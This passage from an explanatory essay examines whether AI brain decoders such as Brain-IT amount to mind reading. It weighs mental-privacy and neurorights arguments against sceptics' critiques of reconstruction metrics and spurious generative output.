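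The medical promise of brain decoding makes the privacy worry harder to dismiss. A decoder that lets a locked-in patient communicate has to recover thoughts the patient has not been able to express, which is what mind reading means. Researchers can't develop that ability so that it works only on patients. Judy Illes, a neuroethicist, told the magazine that using the approach to help people with neurological conditions was "tremendously exciting", and people who worry about mental privacy have no reason to disagree. Their worry is about its use on people who, unlike these patients, don't want their thoughts understood.

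Some of the people who build decoders are uneasy about them. Crawford relates that Huth, on seeing the language decoder work, found it rather frightening. Yuste told Crawford about a telephone call from Edward Chang, who could not sleep. Chang's team at the University of California had given a paralysed woman, Ann Johnson, a way to speak through 253 electrodes on the surface of her brain. Yuste said Chang could not sleep because he had understood both the power of the technology and its dangers. Builders know better than anyone what their systems can do, so their unease deserves some weight, but they are also more likely than most to believe that their field will succeed.

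### Recordings and later decoders

Brain-IT is an example of a new decoder getting more out of old recordings. The Minnesota team finished scanning its eight volunteers before Stable Diffusion existed. Takagi and Nishimoto used four of those people's scans for their reconstructions, and in 2025 the Weizmann team produced better ones from the same dataset. The volunteers had given written consent, but nobody could have told them how much a decoder would recover from their data several years later.

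The information in this case is harmless, since it shows only that someone looked at a picture of two giraffes. A later decoder also can't recover information that a recording never contained. Someone who spends an hour looking at photographs of kitchens and baseball games may reveal very little about their politics or their marriage, however good the software becomes. The risk of storing a recording grows with its length and variety.

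This is why much of the concern is about wearable devices. Crawford discusses a "thinking cap" that Jack Gallant, the Berkeley neuroscientist, imagined in 2021. A company would pay people $30,000 a year to wear a cap that recorded their brain activity along with what they saw and heard in daily life. Such data would be wonderful for a scientist who wants to map the brain's functions. Crawford expects that students in debt would sign up first and gig workers next, and that consent would become increasingly hard to refuse. In 2017, Yuste, Goering and colleagues had proposed strict regulation of the sale and commercial transfer of neural data, which they compared to laws that forbid people to sell their organs.

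Nobody sells Gallant's cap, but companies sell simpler headsets that record electrical activity at the scalp. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, surveyed 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. Crawford reports that all but one had unrestricted access to their users' brain data, two thirds could share it with third parties and two were already selling it. The foundation campaigns for new rights, so it has an interest in the result, and headset recordings are far coarser than fMRI. Still, the survey shows that companies already collect and keep brain data, well before any decoder could do much with it.

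### Acting early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to brain decoding. When a technology is new, society can easily change it but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Those who want mental privacy protected now emphasize that waiting would make brain decoding harder to control.

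One of Crawford's examples partly supports them. The company BrainCo supplied Chinese primary schools with headbands meant to measure pupils' attention. The data went to the company's servers, where teachers could see it but pupils and their parents could not. So BrainCo put brain sensors on children before anyone had settled who should have access to the data. But the project ended soon after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it, which suggests that late action can sometimes work, at least against a small pilot.

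Early rules, however, may be badly aimed. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues that new laws will shape how scientists gather, share and reuse brain data, and that rules about use would protect basic research. Brain-IT depends on recordings that other researchers kept and shared. A strict rule against storing or sharing brain scans would address the risk of later decoding, but it would also have prevented much of the research that could help patients.

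Some of the people with most to gain from the technology also want their brain data protected. Newsroom America, summarising a *MIT Technology Review* report of November 2026, describes guidelines that volunteers in brain-implant trials wrote for researchers. The group, led by Ian Burkhart, asked researchers to protect brain data, pay volunteers and maintain the implants after a trial ends. The request probably doesn't come from a fear of science, since these volunteers agreed to have electrodes implanted in their heads.

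### Why thoughts might deserve more than other data

The argument so far depends on the assumption that access to a person's thoughts would be worse than access to their bank statements or medical records. If it would be no worse, ordinary data protection should be enough.

In *Can AI Read Your Mind?*, Cottier (2023) starts from the common picture of minds as "impenetrable fortresses", whose contents other people learn only when we put them into words. Speaking and writing let people choose which thoughts to share. People entertain ideas they later reject, imagine things they would never do, and rehearse remarks they decide not to make. A diary is also private, but its owner chose to write it, and people can't choose in the same way not to think. If others could see these thoughts, people might censor themselves before they had worked out what they believed.

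In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno argued that privacy law mostly protects information that is already outside a person's head. A brain recording can capture information before the person has decided to disclose it, including information they are not aware of. Ienca and Andorno therefore proposed a right to mental privacy, along with three others: cognitive liberty (the freedom to use neurotechnology or refuse it), mental integrity (protection from harmful interference with the brain) and psychological continuity (protection from unwanted changes to one's personality).

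Yuste's main concern is identity. He told Crawford that the mind should be the refuge of our identity, and that we must not let others break in to hoard and sell brain data. La Prensa's interview with him, *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*, calls the mind the last frontier of human privacy. In 2017 he brought together 25 scientists, doctors, ethicists, lawyers and technologists at Columbia University for three days. They concluded that neurotechnology was a human-rights issue, because the brain produces the mind and the mind makes us human. Columbia University's *Experts call for ethics rules to protect privacy, free will, as brain implants advance* (2017) publicised the group's warning that innovation without regulation "spells trouble for humanity".

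Yuste's alarm also comes from an experiment in his own laboratory, in which his team read activity in the brains of mice and then used it to control their behavior. The researchers taught mice to lick a spout when stripes on a screen moved up and down, and to stop when the stripes moved sideways. They recorded which neurons in the visual cortex responded to each pattern, then switched off the screen and used lasers to activate the same neurons. The mice licked as many times as they had for the real stripes, and after the same delay. Yuste told Crawford that scientists will be able to do to people tomorrow what they can do to mice today. That is a large leap, because the method requires neurons that scientists have altered to respond to light, and an fMRI scanner can't put an image into anyone's head. But the experiment explains why Yuste sees brain decoding as more than another way to collect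 data.

Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, bases the case on freedom. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), she defends a right to cognitive liberty, by which she means self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. Her concept is broader than Ienca and Andorno's and includes mental privacy, freedom of thought and the freedom to use neurotechnology on oneself. Because it includes that last freedom, her view does not lead to a general ban. She also accepts some monitoring, such as detecting fatigue in lorry drivers, if it is limited to that purpose. Farahany later co-chaired the expert group that prepared UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025.

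One objection is that search histories and private messages already reveal a great deal about what people think, probably far more than any headset on sale, while much of what a brain recording contains is trivial. This is a good reason not to treat every brain measurement as deserving special protection. The objection is weaker against Ienca and Andorno's point about choice, because people choose to type their search queries. Their argument supports the strongest protection for unexpressed thoughts and much weaker protection for, say, a measure of drowsiness.

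An inaccurate decoder could also do harm. Crawford describes a murder case in Dubai in which police recorded a suspect's brain waves while showing him a picture of the weapon. The signal reportedly spiked, and the suspect confessed when he learned of this. The test is meant to detect recognition, not decode thoughts. But a suspect feels pressure because he believes the machine can detect guilt, and an innocent person might believe that too. Systems like Brain-IT add another danger because their image generators can produce a convincing picture from weak evidence. A police officer or an employer who had read that AI reads thoughts might mistake that picture for a memory.

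### The step that carries most weight

The argument depends above all on whether decoders can progress from reconstructing pictures people are looking at to reading thoughts they have kept to themselves. If they can't, greater accuracy and smaller data needs will only make them better at copying photographs, and old brain recordings will reveal little that anyone wants to hide.

The move would succeed only if unexpressed thoughts left patterns in the recording that were strong and specific enough to tell one thought from another. A decoder would also have to learn what those patterns mean, which is harder than with photographs because nobody else can check what a person was thinking. For Sprague's word "surreptitiously" to apply, the decoder would have to work on someone who had not agreed to it. BBC Science Focus' *This machine can read your mind and translate how you see the world* reported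 that participants in the Texas experiments could defeat the language decoder by counting, naming animals or telling themselves a story, but added that future technology might get round this.

The strong version does not require any of this to be certain, or even likely. On a simple cost-benefit view, acting now is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that decoders will reach unexpressed thoughts, *L* is the harm that early protection would prevent and later protection would not, and *C* is the cost of acting early. (Yuste might refuse to weigh a human right in this way.) A ban on selling brain data without the person's explicit permission, or a right to have one's recordings deleted, costs research little and would make sense even if *p* were small. Restrictions on sharing scans between laboratories cost far more, and the results with photographs are not enough to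 justify them.

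## The case that Brain-IT does not read thoughts

Mind reading would have to supply information that only the participant had. The researchers in Minnesota always knew which photograph a participant was looking at, because they had put it on the screen. Brain-IT reconstructs a rough version of that photograph from the participant's brain activity. This is a real scientific achievement and much harder than pointing a camera at the screen, but the camera would produce a more accurate copy, and the reconstruction reveals nothing the participant was keeping private.

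People who take this view can accept every result in the paper. They regard better copies of photographs as progress in understanding vision, and think even perfect copies would reveal very little about whether anyone can decode a memory, an intention or an opinion.

### Who has said it

Journalists wrote most of the denials in the autumn 2026 coverage, and Blizovsky was the most direct. In his 11 October Q&A, he answered "Is this mind reading?" by stating what the study had demonstrated, and "Is the reconstruction always accurate?" with a plain no. He doesn't attribute these answers to anyone on the team, so they rest on his own reading of the research, which is good and which anyone can check against the paper.

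Haidamashko, writing on 2 November, claims more authority by reporting that "scientists" stress that this is not mind reading "in the classical sense", but he names none of them. His source is an article in Merkur, whose web address includes the question of how close research is to mind reading, and Merkur relied on the preprint. The denial can't come from the preprint's main text, where the term "mind reading" never appears, and Irani reportedly thinks it is a good name for the laboratory's work. The denial may therefore come from an outside scientist, or from a journalist summarising the system's limits. It is correct either way, but Haidamashko's report doesn't establish that the people who built Brain-IT made it.

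In the Live Science report of 13 November, Brain-IT author Roman Beliy explains how the encoder represents voxels, without supporting or rejecting the mind-reading label.

In their abstract, Beliy and colleagues say that they reconstruct "images seen by people", which they call "a non-invasive window into the human brain". The second phrase is loose enough to encourage a headline writer, but the first is exact. Researchers competing for a place at a major conference have every reason to report their system's most impressive result, so if Brain-IT had recovered thoughts, they would almost certainly have said so.

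The most detailed arguments from outside experts came three years earlier and concerned a predecessor, Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder. In 2023 Scientific American interviewed four researchers who had not worked on that decoder. One of them, Shailee Jain of the University of Texas, said, "I don't think we're mind reading." The researchers' reasons matter more than their verdicts, because Brain-IT has overcome only some of the limits they described.

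### One task at a time

Jain's main reason was that a decoder is good only at the task it was trained for. A model trained on how people perceive images won't work for decoding the concepts they are thinking about.

Brain-IT can only produce pictures, so it would produce one even if the person in the scanner had their eyes closed and was worrying about the rent. The picture would probably have little to do with rent. Many thoughts can't be shown in a picture at all. A picture can show a fridge with no milk in it, but not the belief that somebody else should have bought some. This limit applies in principle to any decoder that produces only pictures, however accurate it becomes.

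This limit does not apply to decoding in general, because researchers can choose a different output. Jain mentioned that several teams, including her own, were already building models for concepts. Irani's laboratory moved from pictures to language within seven months of posting the Brain-IT preprint. *Brain-IT-VQA* (Beliy, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2026) combines brain decoding with a language model that answers questions about a picture, and tests it with 20 controlled questions for each image. The questions still concern pictures the person has seen. Blizovsky reports that the laboratory is also looking at sound.

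Decoders also sometimes work on tasks they weren't trained for. Huth's group trained the Texas language decoder on people listening to podcasts. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* reports that it could also reproduce, with surprising accuracy, stories that people only imagined telling. It could guess the story of a short film they watched, though less accurately. Jerry Tang, one of the Texas researchers, concluded that brain data hold "a lot more information" than scientists had first thought.

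That result is evidence against the claim that decoders work only on the tasks researchers explicitly trained them for. Still, nobody should assume a decoder works on a new task until someone has tried it. That is enough to reject the headlines about Brain-IT, since its team tested it only on pictures people were looking at. It takes experiments on mental imagery to find out whether visual decoders also work on imagined scenes.

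### The scanner and the person inside it

Some of the objections are practical. Allison Parshall, who wrote the 2023 article, pointed out that a decoder could work only on someone who had agreed to lie perfectly still and concentrate on thousands of images in a "clanging, claustrophobic MRI tube". Lynn Le, a computational neuroscientist at Radboud University, said that each person needed a custom model and a great deal of high-quality data because "everybody's brain is really different".

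Le's objection was right for the decoder she was discussing. But Brain-IT needs only an hour of scans from a new person, so engineers have removed much of that objection in about three years. The person still has to spend the hour in the scanner and pay attention to the pictures. Whether an unwilling person could spoil the recording is a separate question.

The size of the machine is also an engineering problem, though a harder one. Discover Magazine's *Decoding Thoughts* lists dependence on slow, expensive and bulky equipment among the limitations of MindLLM, a system that turns fMRI recordings into text. It suggests that future researchers could try electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, or functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track blood oxygen. Both are portable. Consumer EEG devices such as Muse and Emotiv are already on the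 market, according to *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, and in 2023 Apple obtained a patent on earbuds with electrodes that could in theory collect EEG data.

A portable Brain-IT is unlikely soon, because scalp recordings are much coarser than fMRI. But fMRI measures a slow blood response, which blurs together thoughts that follow one another quickly. A stronger magnet would not fix this, so researchers would have to measure something other than blood.

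### Convincing pictures

A convincing picture may not be an accurate one, as Haidamashko warns, and the experts in Scientific American help to explain why. Iris Groen, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that Stable Diffusion can already draw a dog on a skateboard if somebody asks for one. When a decoder built on that model draws the dog, the scan may have supplied little more than the equivalent of that request and a rough layout, while details such as the fur and the wheels can come from the generator.

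Ambuj Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and co-author of the *Mind reader* paper, was excited that the method worked at all. He also said that Stable Diffusion doesn't necessarily process images the way the brain does, even when it gets a similar result. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about how the brain represents a scene.

A reconstruction's realism can be a poor guide to how much information it contains from the brain. In 2019, researchers in Kyoto used a deep neural network to reconstruct pictures people had seen from their fMRI scans. The results looked more like abstract paintings than photographs, but they contained enough information for human judges to match them accurately to the originals. A modern generator could make them look far more realistic without any new measurements from the brain.

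Decoders look more like mind-reading machines than they did in 2019 partly because image generators have improved. That can't be the whole reason, because Brain-IT also beats systems that use similar generators. Separate tests can estimate how much the generator contributes. Whatever that contribution is, a decoder that always returns one sharp picture has to fill the gaps in a noisy scan with information from elsewhere. Better scans would narrow those gaps. Until then, laboratories could make them visible by publishing several different reconstructions from the same scan.

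### The dispute over the term

Scientists use the term "mind reading" nearly as freely as journalists do. Gilbert and Russo (2024) examined 1,017 academic articles and found that up to 91 percent suggested mind reading was possible, though that is a much weaker claim than saying it has been done. They also found that imprecise and inconsistent use of the term led to claims that AI and brain–computer interfaces already had abilities they lack and may never have. Researchers have used this vocabulary for years, so it's hard to blame the Brain-IT headlines on newspapers alone.

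One response is to define the term properly. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022), in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, complain that neither enthusiasts nor sceptics have said what would count as evidence for their view. They propose two conditions, among others, that apply once training is over and the decoder is at work:

1. The decoder must not rely on the person intentionally producing words or other conventional symbols.
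2. The prediction must use brain data and nothing else, so a model that also used the person's reaction times would not qualify.

The first condition excludes some technologies that sound much like mind reading. The AlterEgo device from MIT's Media Lab turns silent speech into text by detecting electrical signals from muscles in the face and neck. Its promoters call it "thought-to-text", but the user is deliberately forming words. Rathkopf and his colleagues also exclude a proposed method for paralysed patients who can no longer speak. The patient counts backwards from 100 to mean "yes" or imagines a placid lake to mean "no". Counting raises activity in a language area of the brain, and a device detects the difference. The patient is communicating through a code agreed on with the doctor.

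This example weakens the argument that medical progress must threaten mental privacy. The patient chooses to send "yes", so at least some of the medical benefit is available without mind reading. However, a code of this kind is slow and wouldn't help someone too badly injured to learn it.

Brain-IT passes both conditions, which counts against the sceptics. Participants were not communicating when they looked at the pictures, and the decoder received only voxel activity. They pressed buttons to report repeated pictures, but Brain-IT does not receive those answers. Rathkopf and colleagues also grade experiments on four scales: granularity, generalizability, independence from the stimulus and independence from background knowledge. Brain-IT would score fairly well on granularity, since it recovers a layout as well as a category. It would score about as badly as possible on independence from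 the stimulus, because everything it decodes is a response to a picture on a screen. If mind reading comes in degrees like this, it is still wrong to say that AI reads thoughts, but saying that Brain-IT has nothing to do with mind reading goes too far.

In *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology* (2024), Stephen Rainey argues that using large language models to turn brain data into text is impressive but "different in principle" from mind reading, not just different in degree. He says such a model transforms data according to patterns in a huge body of writing, whereas people use language on the basis of reasons. He concludes that brain data don't reveal mental content directly, although a model can use them to make predictions about it.

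In *Neurorights versus externalism about mental content*, Rainey tests fears of mind reading against philosophical accounts of what gives a thought its content. According to externalism, that content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. If so, two people could have similar brain activity while thinking about different things, and a scan alone couldn't show what either was thinking about. But a decoder also uses calibration data that connect the person's brain activity to things in the world, in this case thousands of known photographs.

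Rainey's distinction between revealing and predicting is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it is much less reassuring to someone with a secret. If an employer could predict from brain data that an employee was planning to resign, and was usually right, the employee would not care whether the software had grasped any reasons. Rainey accepts that protecting the mind from prying is prudent. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) also treats decoding as inference, and still examines what legal and ethical guardrails it needs.

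### What exaggeration costs

Sceptics also object that the "mind-reading" label does harm, whoever uses it, and one possible harm is bad policy. Gilbert and Russo found hype in claims about the technology and also in the ethics literature, where authors used the fictional prospect of AI mind reading to call for new human rights. *Neurorights in the Constitution* (2024) describes the call to protect the mind before it is too late as an "updated version of the fear of technology". Gálvez, a sceptic interviewed for *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, said that some of the most visible support for such rights came with greatly exaggerated claims about the devices, and worried that the debate was displacing attention from other matters.

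A legislator who took the Brain-IT headlines literally might write rules for machines that decode thoughts and overlook the cruder headsets people can already buy. *Neurorights, Mental Privacy, and Mind Reading* distinguishes natural mind reading (what people do when they interpret one another) from digital and neurotechnological kinds, and argues that digital systems create similar threats to privacy. A law aimed only at brain scanners would not cover those systems. Still, limits on selling headset data could be sensible even if the politician who proposed them had badly misunderstood Brain-IT.

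Exaggeration may also frighten patients and research volunteers. Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, discuss the worry that people whose minds were open to view would no longer be free to think in private. A false belief that a scanner exposes thoughts could have much the same effect. Patients might refuse a useful scan, and volunteers might spend the session trying not to think about a secret. The Minnesota team needed people willing to return for up to 40 sessions, so losing even a modest number of volunteers would hurt this kind of research. Exaggeration may also lead families of unresponsive patients to expect a conversation that no existing decoder can provide.

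These harms are plausible, but Gilbert and Russo counted articles rather than refused scans or disappointed families, so the size of the effect is unclear. Privacy campaigners aren't solely responsible for them. The Weizmann Institute publicised its own research as "mind-reading", a term that attracts reporters but can also alarm volunteers.

### "Not yet"

The subheading of Scientific American's 2023 article reads "But this isn't mind reading—yet". The "yet" is a problem for anyone who uses the argument that Brain-IT does not read thoughts as reassurance, because "not yet" describes the present and is no reason to expect the obstacle to last.

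Researchers have long said that brain decoders cannot yet read minds. In 2008, Kendrick Kay and colleagues at Berkeley published a decoder that picked the right photograph out of 120 in 92 percent of cases for one volunteer and 72 percent for the other, compared with less than 1 percent for guessing. The researchers noted that mind-reading scans would not arrive any time soon, according to Science News Explores' *Mind-reading machine*. But they also hoped that such a decoder might "perhaps even" reach the visual content of dreams and imagery, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Do You See What I See?*. Eighteen years later, Brain-IT's developers want to make dreams visible, Diemer reports.

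Sceptics can fairly say that "not soon" has been a good forecast. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review for 2026, as quoted by The Sociable, describes most advances in neuroscience as incremental and says popular interest "vastly exceeds" scientific understanding. But incremental advances add up, and over the same eighteen years decoders stopped needing a list of candidate pictures and began to work for a new person after an hour of scans. Even the cautious Haidamashko thinks Brain-IT could lead to much wider abilities.

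In 2023, Jain denied that her field was reading minds, but she also told Scientific American that the technology's limits were "not a good enough excuse to take potential harms of decoding lightly". She thought it was already time to consider privacy, before anyone could misuse a decoder.

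## How much of the picture comes from the brain

Privacy campaigners and sceptics can draw different conclusions from the same reconstruction because the picture doesn't show where its contents came from. If almost all of Brain-IT's picture of two giraffes came from the scan, decoders already extract a great deal from brain recordings, but if the image generator supplied most of it, the picture reveals much less about the person in the scanner.

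A realistic picture used to be fairly good evidence that a decoder had captured what someone saw. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, use Bayes' rule to explain why it no longer is. Let *T* mean that a reconstruction is true to what the person saw, and *R* that it looks realistic. Then

Pr(*T* | *R*) = Pr(*R* | *T*) × Pr(*T*) / Pr(*R*).

When few methods could produce a realistic picture from brain data, Pr(*R*) was small, so a realistic result made *T* much more likely. A diffusion model makes nearly every output realistic, so Pr(*R*) and Pr(*R* | *T*) are both close to 1, and Pr(*T* | *R*) is roughly equal to Pr(*T*). An observer therefore has little reason to trust a picture more because it looks realistic. Comparing reconstructions with the original photographs gives better evidence.

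### What the scores measure

Beliy and colleagues make that comparison using eight standard measures, averaged over four participants. Their table also gives separate scores for Brain-IT's two branches. The low-level branch works out the layout without a diffusion model, and the semantic branch uses one to supply the content.

| Measure | MindEye2 | Low-level branch alone | Semantic branch alone | Complete Brain-IT |
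|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.322 | 0.438 | 0.336 | 0.386 |
| Structural similarity | 0.431 | 0.505 | 0.431 | 0.486 |
| AlexNet layer 2, two-way | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| AlexNet layer 5, two-way | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Inception, two-way | 95.4% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| CLIP, two-way | 93.0% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.602 | 0.564 |
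| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.344 | 0.480 | 0.345 | 0.320 |

The complete system beats all ten earlier decoders in the paper's comparison on seven of the eight measures. The exception is CLIP, on which a 2024 system called NeuroVLA scored 97.5 percent. Brain-IT's lead over NeuroVLA on SwAV means little, because it is only 0.001 and NeuroVLA's scores come from 982 test pictures rather than 1,000. Brain-IT's lead in pixel correlation is much larger.

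For *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, researchers at Seoul National University and Microsoft Research Asia trained Brain-IT themselves, without the 120,000 extra photographs, and got similar scores. Their pixel correlation was 0.362 and their CLIP score was 95.6 percent. The Weizmann team reported 0.365 and 95.2 percent for the same version.

Pixel correlation compares the two images point by point. Structural similarity compares small patches for brightness, contrast and pattern, and the standard version ignores colour. Structural similarity is a poor guide to how much a decoder has learned about a person's brain. When the Seoul group cut one participant's training pictures from 9,000 to 225, Brain-IT's pixel correlation fell from 0.362 to 0.149, but its structural similarity fell only from 0.501 to 0.479.

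The four percentages in the table for each system come from a test called two-way identification. A network such as CLIP converts the reconstruction, the photograph the person saw and one other photograph from the test set into features. The reconstruction passes if its features match the photograph the person saw better than the other one. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time, so a useful scale starts at 50, not zero.

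A score of 96.4 percent sounds close to perfect. But each reconstruction competes against 999 wrong photographs, and 3.6 percent of 999 is about 36. On average, then, some 36 wrong pictures match the reconstruction better than the right one does. (*Concept Generalization* describes the wrong options as other reconstructions. In that case about 36 wrong reconstructions would match the photograph better than the right one, and the arithmetic is the same.)

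A stricter test counts a success only when the right photograph beats all 999 others at once. Guessing would succeed 0.1 percent of the time. In their appendix, Beliy and colleagues report success rates of 39.3 percent for Brain-IT and 23.8 percent for its predecessor, MindEye2, both for the first participant only. Brain-IT is therefore far better than chance, but it still fails to single out the right picture about three times in five.

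Beliy and colleagues at Weizmann also say that many of their field's usual scores are now so high that they give the misleading impression that the problem is nearly solved, and they blame this largely on two-way tests. *Multigranular Evaluation for Brain Visual Decoding* (2025) likewise finds that the standard scores no longer separate good methods from better ones. It proposes scoring objects, their attributes and the relations between them separately.

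### What the generator adds

The coarse picture from the low-level branch matches the original photograph better than the finished picture does on pixel correlation and structural similarity. Combining the branches lowers pixel correlation from 0.438 to 0.386 but raises the CLIP score from 85.8 to 96.4 percent. The generator makes the scene recognisable but loses some fidelity. Part of the drop in pixel correlation comes from how the measure works, since a sharp edge in slightly the wrong place lowers it more than a blur does. Still, a viewer who prefers the finished picture because it looks more like a photograph is choosing the version that matches the original less closely, pixel for pixel.

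The same figures are evidence that the generator does not invent the whole scene. Without the generator, the low-level branch's blurry output still passes the two-way Inception test 95.9 percent of the time. The information in that output came from the scan, supplemented by what the branch had learned about everyday photographs.

The branch test can't isolate the generator's share of the remaining improvement. Both branches use the scan, so the complete system's higher CLIP score reflects additional brain information as well as what the generator has learned about how giraffes look. Separating the two requires a test that restricts or removes the brain information but keeps the generator.

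Two proposals measure how much of a reconstruction comes from the brain. One, *BrainBits* (2024), limits how much information from the brain data reaches the generator, retrains the decoder at each limit, and measures how the reconstructions change. If a very tight limit gives nearly the same scores as a loose one, the decoder needs little information from the brain to do well. *BrainBits* applies the method to Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder, Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser, and a language decoder, all of which predate Brain-IT.

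Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, suggest comparing a decoder's normal score with its score on an uninformative signal. They add a control within each category. For a giraffe picture, the decoder could be given a scan recorded while the person looked at a different giraffe. If the score hardly changes, the decoder recovered little beyond the category "giraffe". Zhang and colleagues present their statistic as a diagnostic aid not yet validated on independent data. The basic check is easy to run because it needs no new scans, but the Brain-IT paper doesn't include one.

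### Failures and chosen examples

In most of the failures that Beliy and colleagues publish, Brain-IT gets either the content or the layout of the scene roughly right and the other wrong. Errors in content are more deceptive. If the low-level branch puts an animal-shaped patch in the right place but the semantic branch picks the wrong animal, the generator draws a convincing image of the wrong animal where the real one stood.

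The paper doesn't say how often this happens, or how the team chose the successful examples it shows. That choice affects readers' impressions more than it affects the scores, which cover every test picture. *Concept Generalization* gives something closer to a failure rate. It ran an automatic object detector on the photographs and the reconstructions, and counted how often an object in the photograph also appeared in the reconstruction. Brain-IT succeeded 49.5 percent of the time when only the same kind of object counted, such as a zebra for a zebra. The rate rose to 67.2 percent when any object from the same broad group counted, such as a giraffe for a zebra.

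These figures give similar weight to every kind of object, including cups and books that may occupy a corner of the scene, so a casual viewer would judge the reconstructions less harshly. But the same reconstructions scored 95.0 percent on the two-way CLIP test, which a picture can easily pass even if it lacks the object someone cares about.

The successful reconstructions that reached newspapers also showed things that were common in the training data, such as the surfer, clock tower and giraffe in Jeffay's article. The first participant's training set contained 309 pictures with surfboards, 368 with clocks and 222 with giraffes. Brain-IT had never trained on those test photographs, but it had trained on many scans of that person looking at similar ones.

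### The charge of spurious reconstruction

This overlap is the basis of the most serious criticism of the field. Shirakawa and colleagues in Kyoto argue that recent decoders mostly combine classification with "hallucination", plausible but false output from a generative model. In their view, a decoder classifies what the person saw as a giraffe, and the generator then produces a picture of one. They compared Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder and Brain-Diffuser with an older method called iCNN. Two of the critics had helped to develop iCNN, so it isn't a neutral comparison.

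The researchers first examined the Natural Scenes Dataset. When they mapped its captions so that similar descriptions lay close together, the captions formed about 40 clusters. A single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe the pictures in each cluster. Training and test pictures shared the same clusters, and many test pictures had nearly the same layout as pictures in the training set.

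Next they tried the decoders on Deeprecon, a dataset designed so that no category in the test pictures appears in the training set. The two newer decoders need captions for training, so the Kyoto group paid people online to write five for each training picture. These decoders' reconstructions still looked realistic but were much less accurate. From scans of people viewing simple geometric shapes, they produced realistic images that looked nothing like the shapes. The older iCNN's pictures were less polished but faithful on both datasets.

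The critics also tested the effect of selecting which pictures to show. For each photograph, Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five images and shown the one most similar to the original. The critics did the same after shuffling the measurements within each voxel, which removed any information about which picture the person saw. The best of five still looked convincing. Brain-Diffuser's developers had not selected images this way, and Takagi and Nishimoto later showed three of five images, chosen at random.

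The explanation involves a simple piece of mathematics. Suppose a linear decoder learns to predict a picture's features from a scan. If *y*ᵢ stands for the features of training picture *i*, every prediction has the form

*ŷ* = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ *y*ᵢ,

where the scan determines only the weights *m*ᵢ. Whatever the person sees, the prediction is a mixture of the training pictures' features. If those pictures come in 40 kinds, the predictions stay close to the 40 kinds, and a scan of something new gets pulled towards one of them. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". They argue that more flexible models, transformers included, may suffer from it even more.

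They checked this by removing one cluster at a time from the training pictures. The features the decoder predicted for the missing cluster often landed in the wrong cluster. Yet the two-way scores frequently stayed above 50 percent, because a prediction can be wrong about what a picture shows and still lie slightly nearer to the right picture than to most others.

A formula from the same paper shows how generous two-way tests can be. Let the test pictures fall into *k* equal categories. Suppose the decoder can only guess between pictures in the same category and chooses correctly between categories with probability *q*. Its expected score is

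(1/*k*) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/*k*) × *q*.

A system that sorted pictures perfectly into two categories, but had no other information about them, would score 75 percent on this measure. With 40 categories it would score 98.75 percent, higher than Brain-IT's CLIP score.

The critics object mainly to narrow data and lenient tests, and they don't regard collapse as inevitable. In their simulations, decoders trained on more kinds of example could identify kinds absent from their training data, even though the total amount of that data stayed the same. The number of kinds needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, which is demanding but much better than exponential growth.

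### How far Brain-IT answers it

Beliy and colleagues don't cite the Kyoto paper in their preprint, but part of their design resembles what the Kyoto critics recommend. The critics found that features from the middle layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network, kept enough detail to recover the original picture and often to tell a new picture from 8,859 training pictures. CLIP features predicted from the brain distinguished the new picture almost 0 percent of the time. Brain-IT's low-level branch builds its coarse picture from the features of a closely related network, VGG-16, in much the same way as iCNN.

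The semantic branch is more open to the criticism because it starts from CLIP features and its training and test photographs all come from COCO. Shirakawa and colleagues add that the internet pictures used to train CLIP and Stable Diffusion probably included COCO. In that case, parts of the system may have been trained on the test photographs before receiving any brain data.

The 1,000-way result is good evidence that Brain-IT does more than sort pictures into 40 kinds. A system that sorted perfectly into 40 equal categories of 25 pictures, then guessed within the category, would pick the right picture 4 percent of the time. Brain-IT managed 39.3 percent. Matching that by sorting alone would take about 393 equal categories and no mistakes. A category that narrow would be something like "two giraffes beside a fence", which is already a fair description of the scene. The real clusters aren't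 equal in size, so these numbers are rough, but unequal sizes can't explain the gap between 4 and 39 percent.

In November 2026, *Concept Generalization* directly tested how well a decoder handles unfamiliar scenes, which is different from recovering detail in familiar ones. For each of COCO's twelve broad groups, such as animals, food and vehicles, it removed every picture containing anything from that group from one participant's training data, then tested the decoder on pictures that contained it. Removing animals, for example, took out more than 1,900 of the 9,000 pictures. The table gives averages over four participants and all twelve groups.

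| Decoder | Object recovered, group in training | Object recovered, group removed | CLIP, group in training | CLIP, group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 93.0% | 83.5% |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 95.0% | 91.9% |

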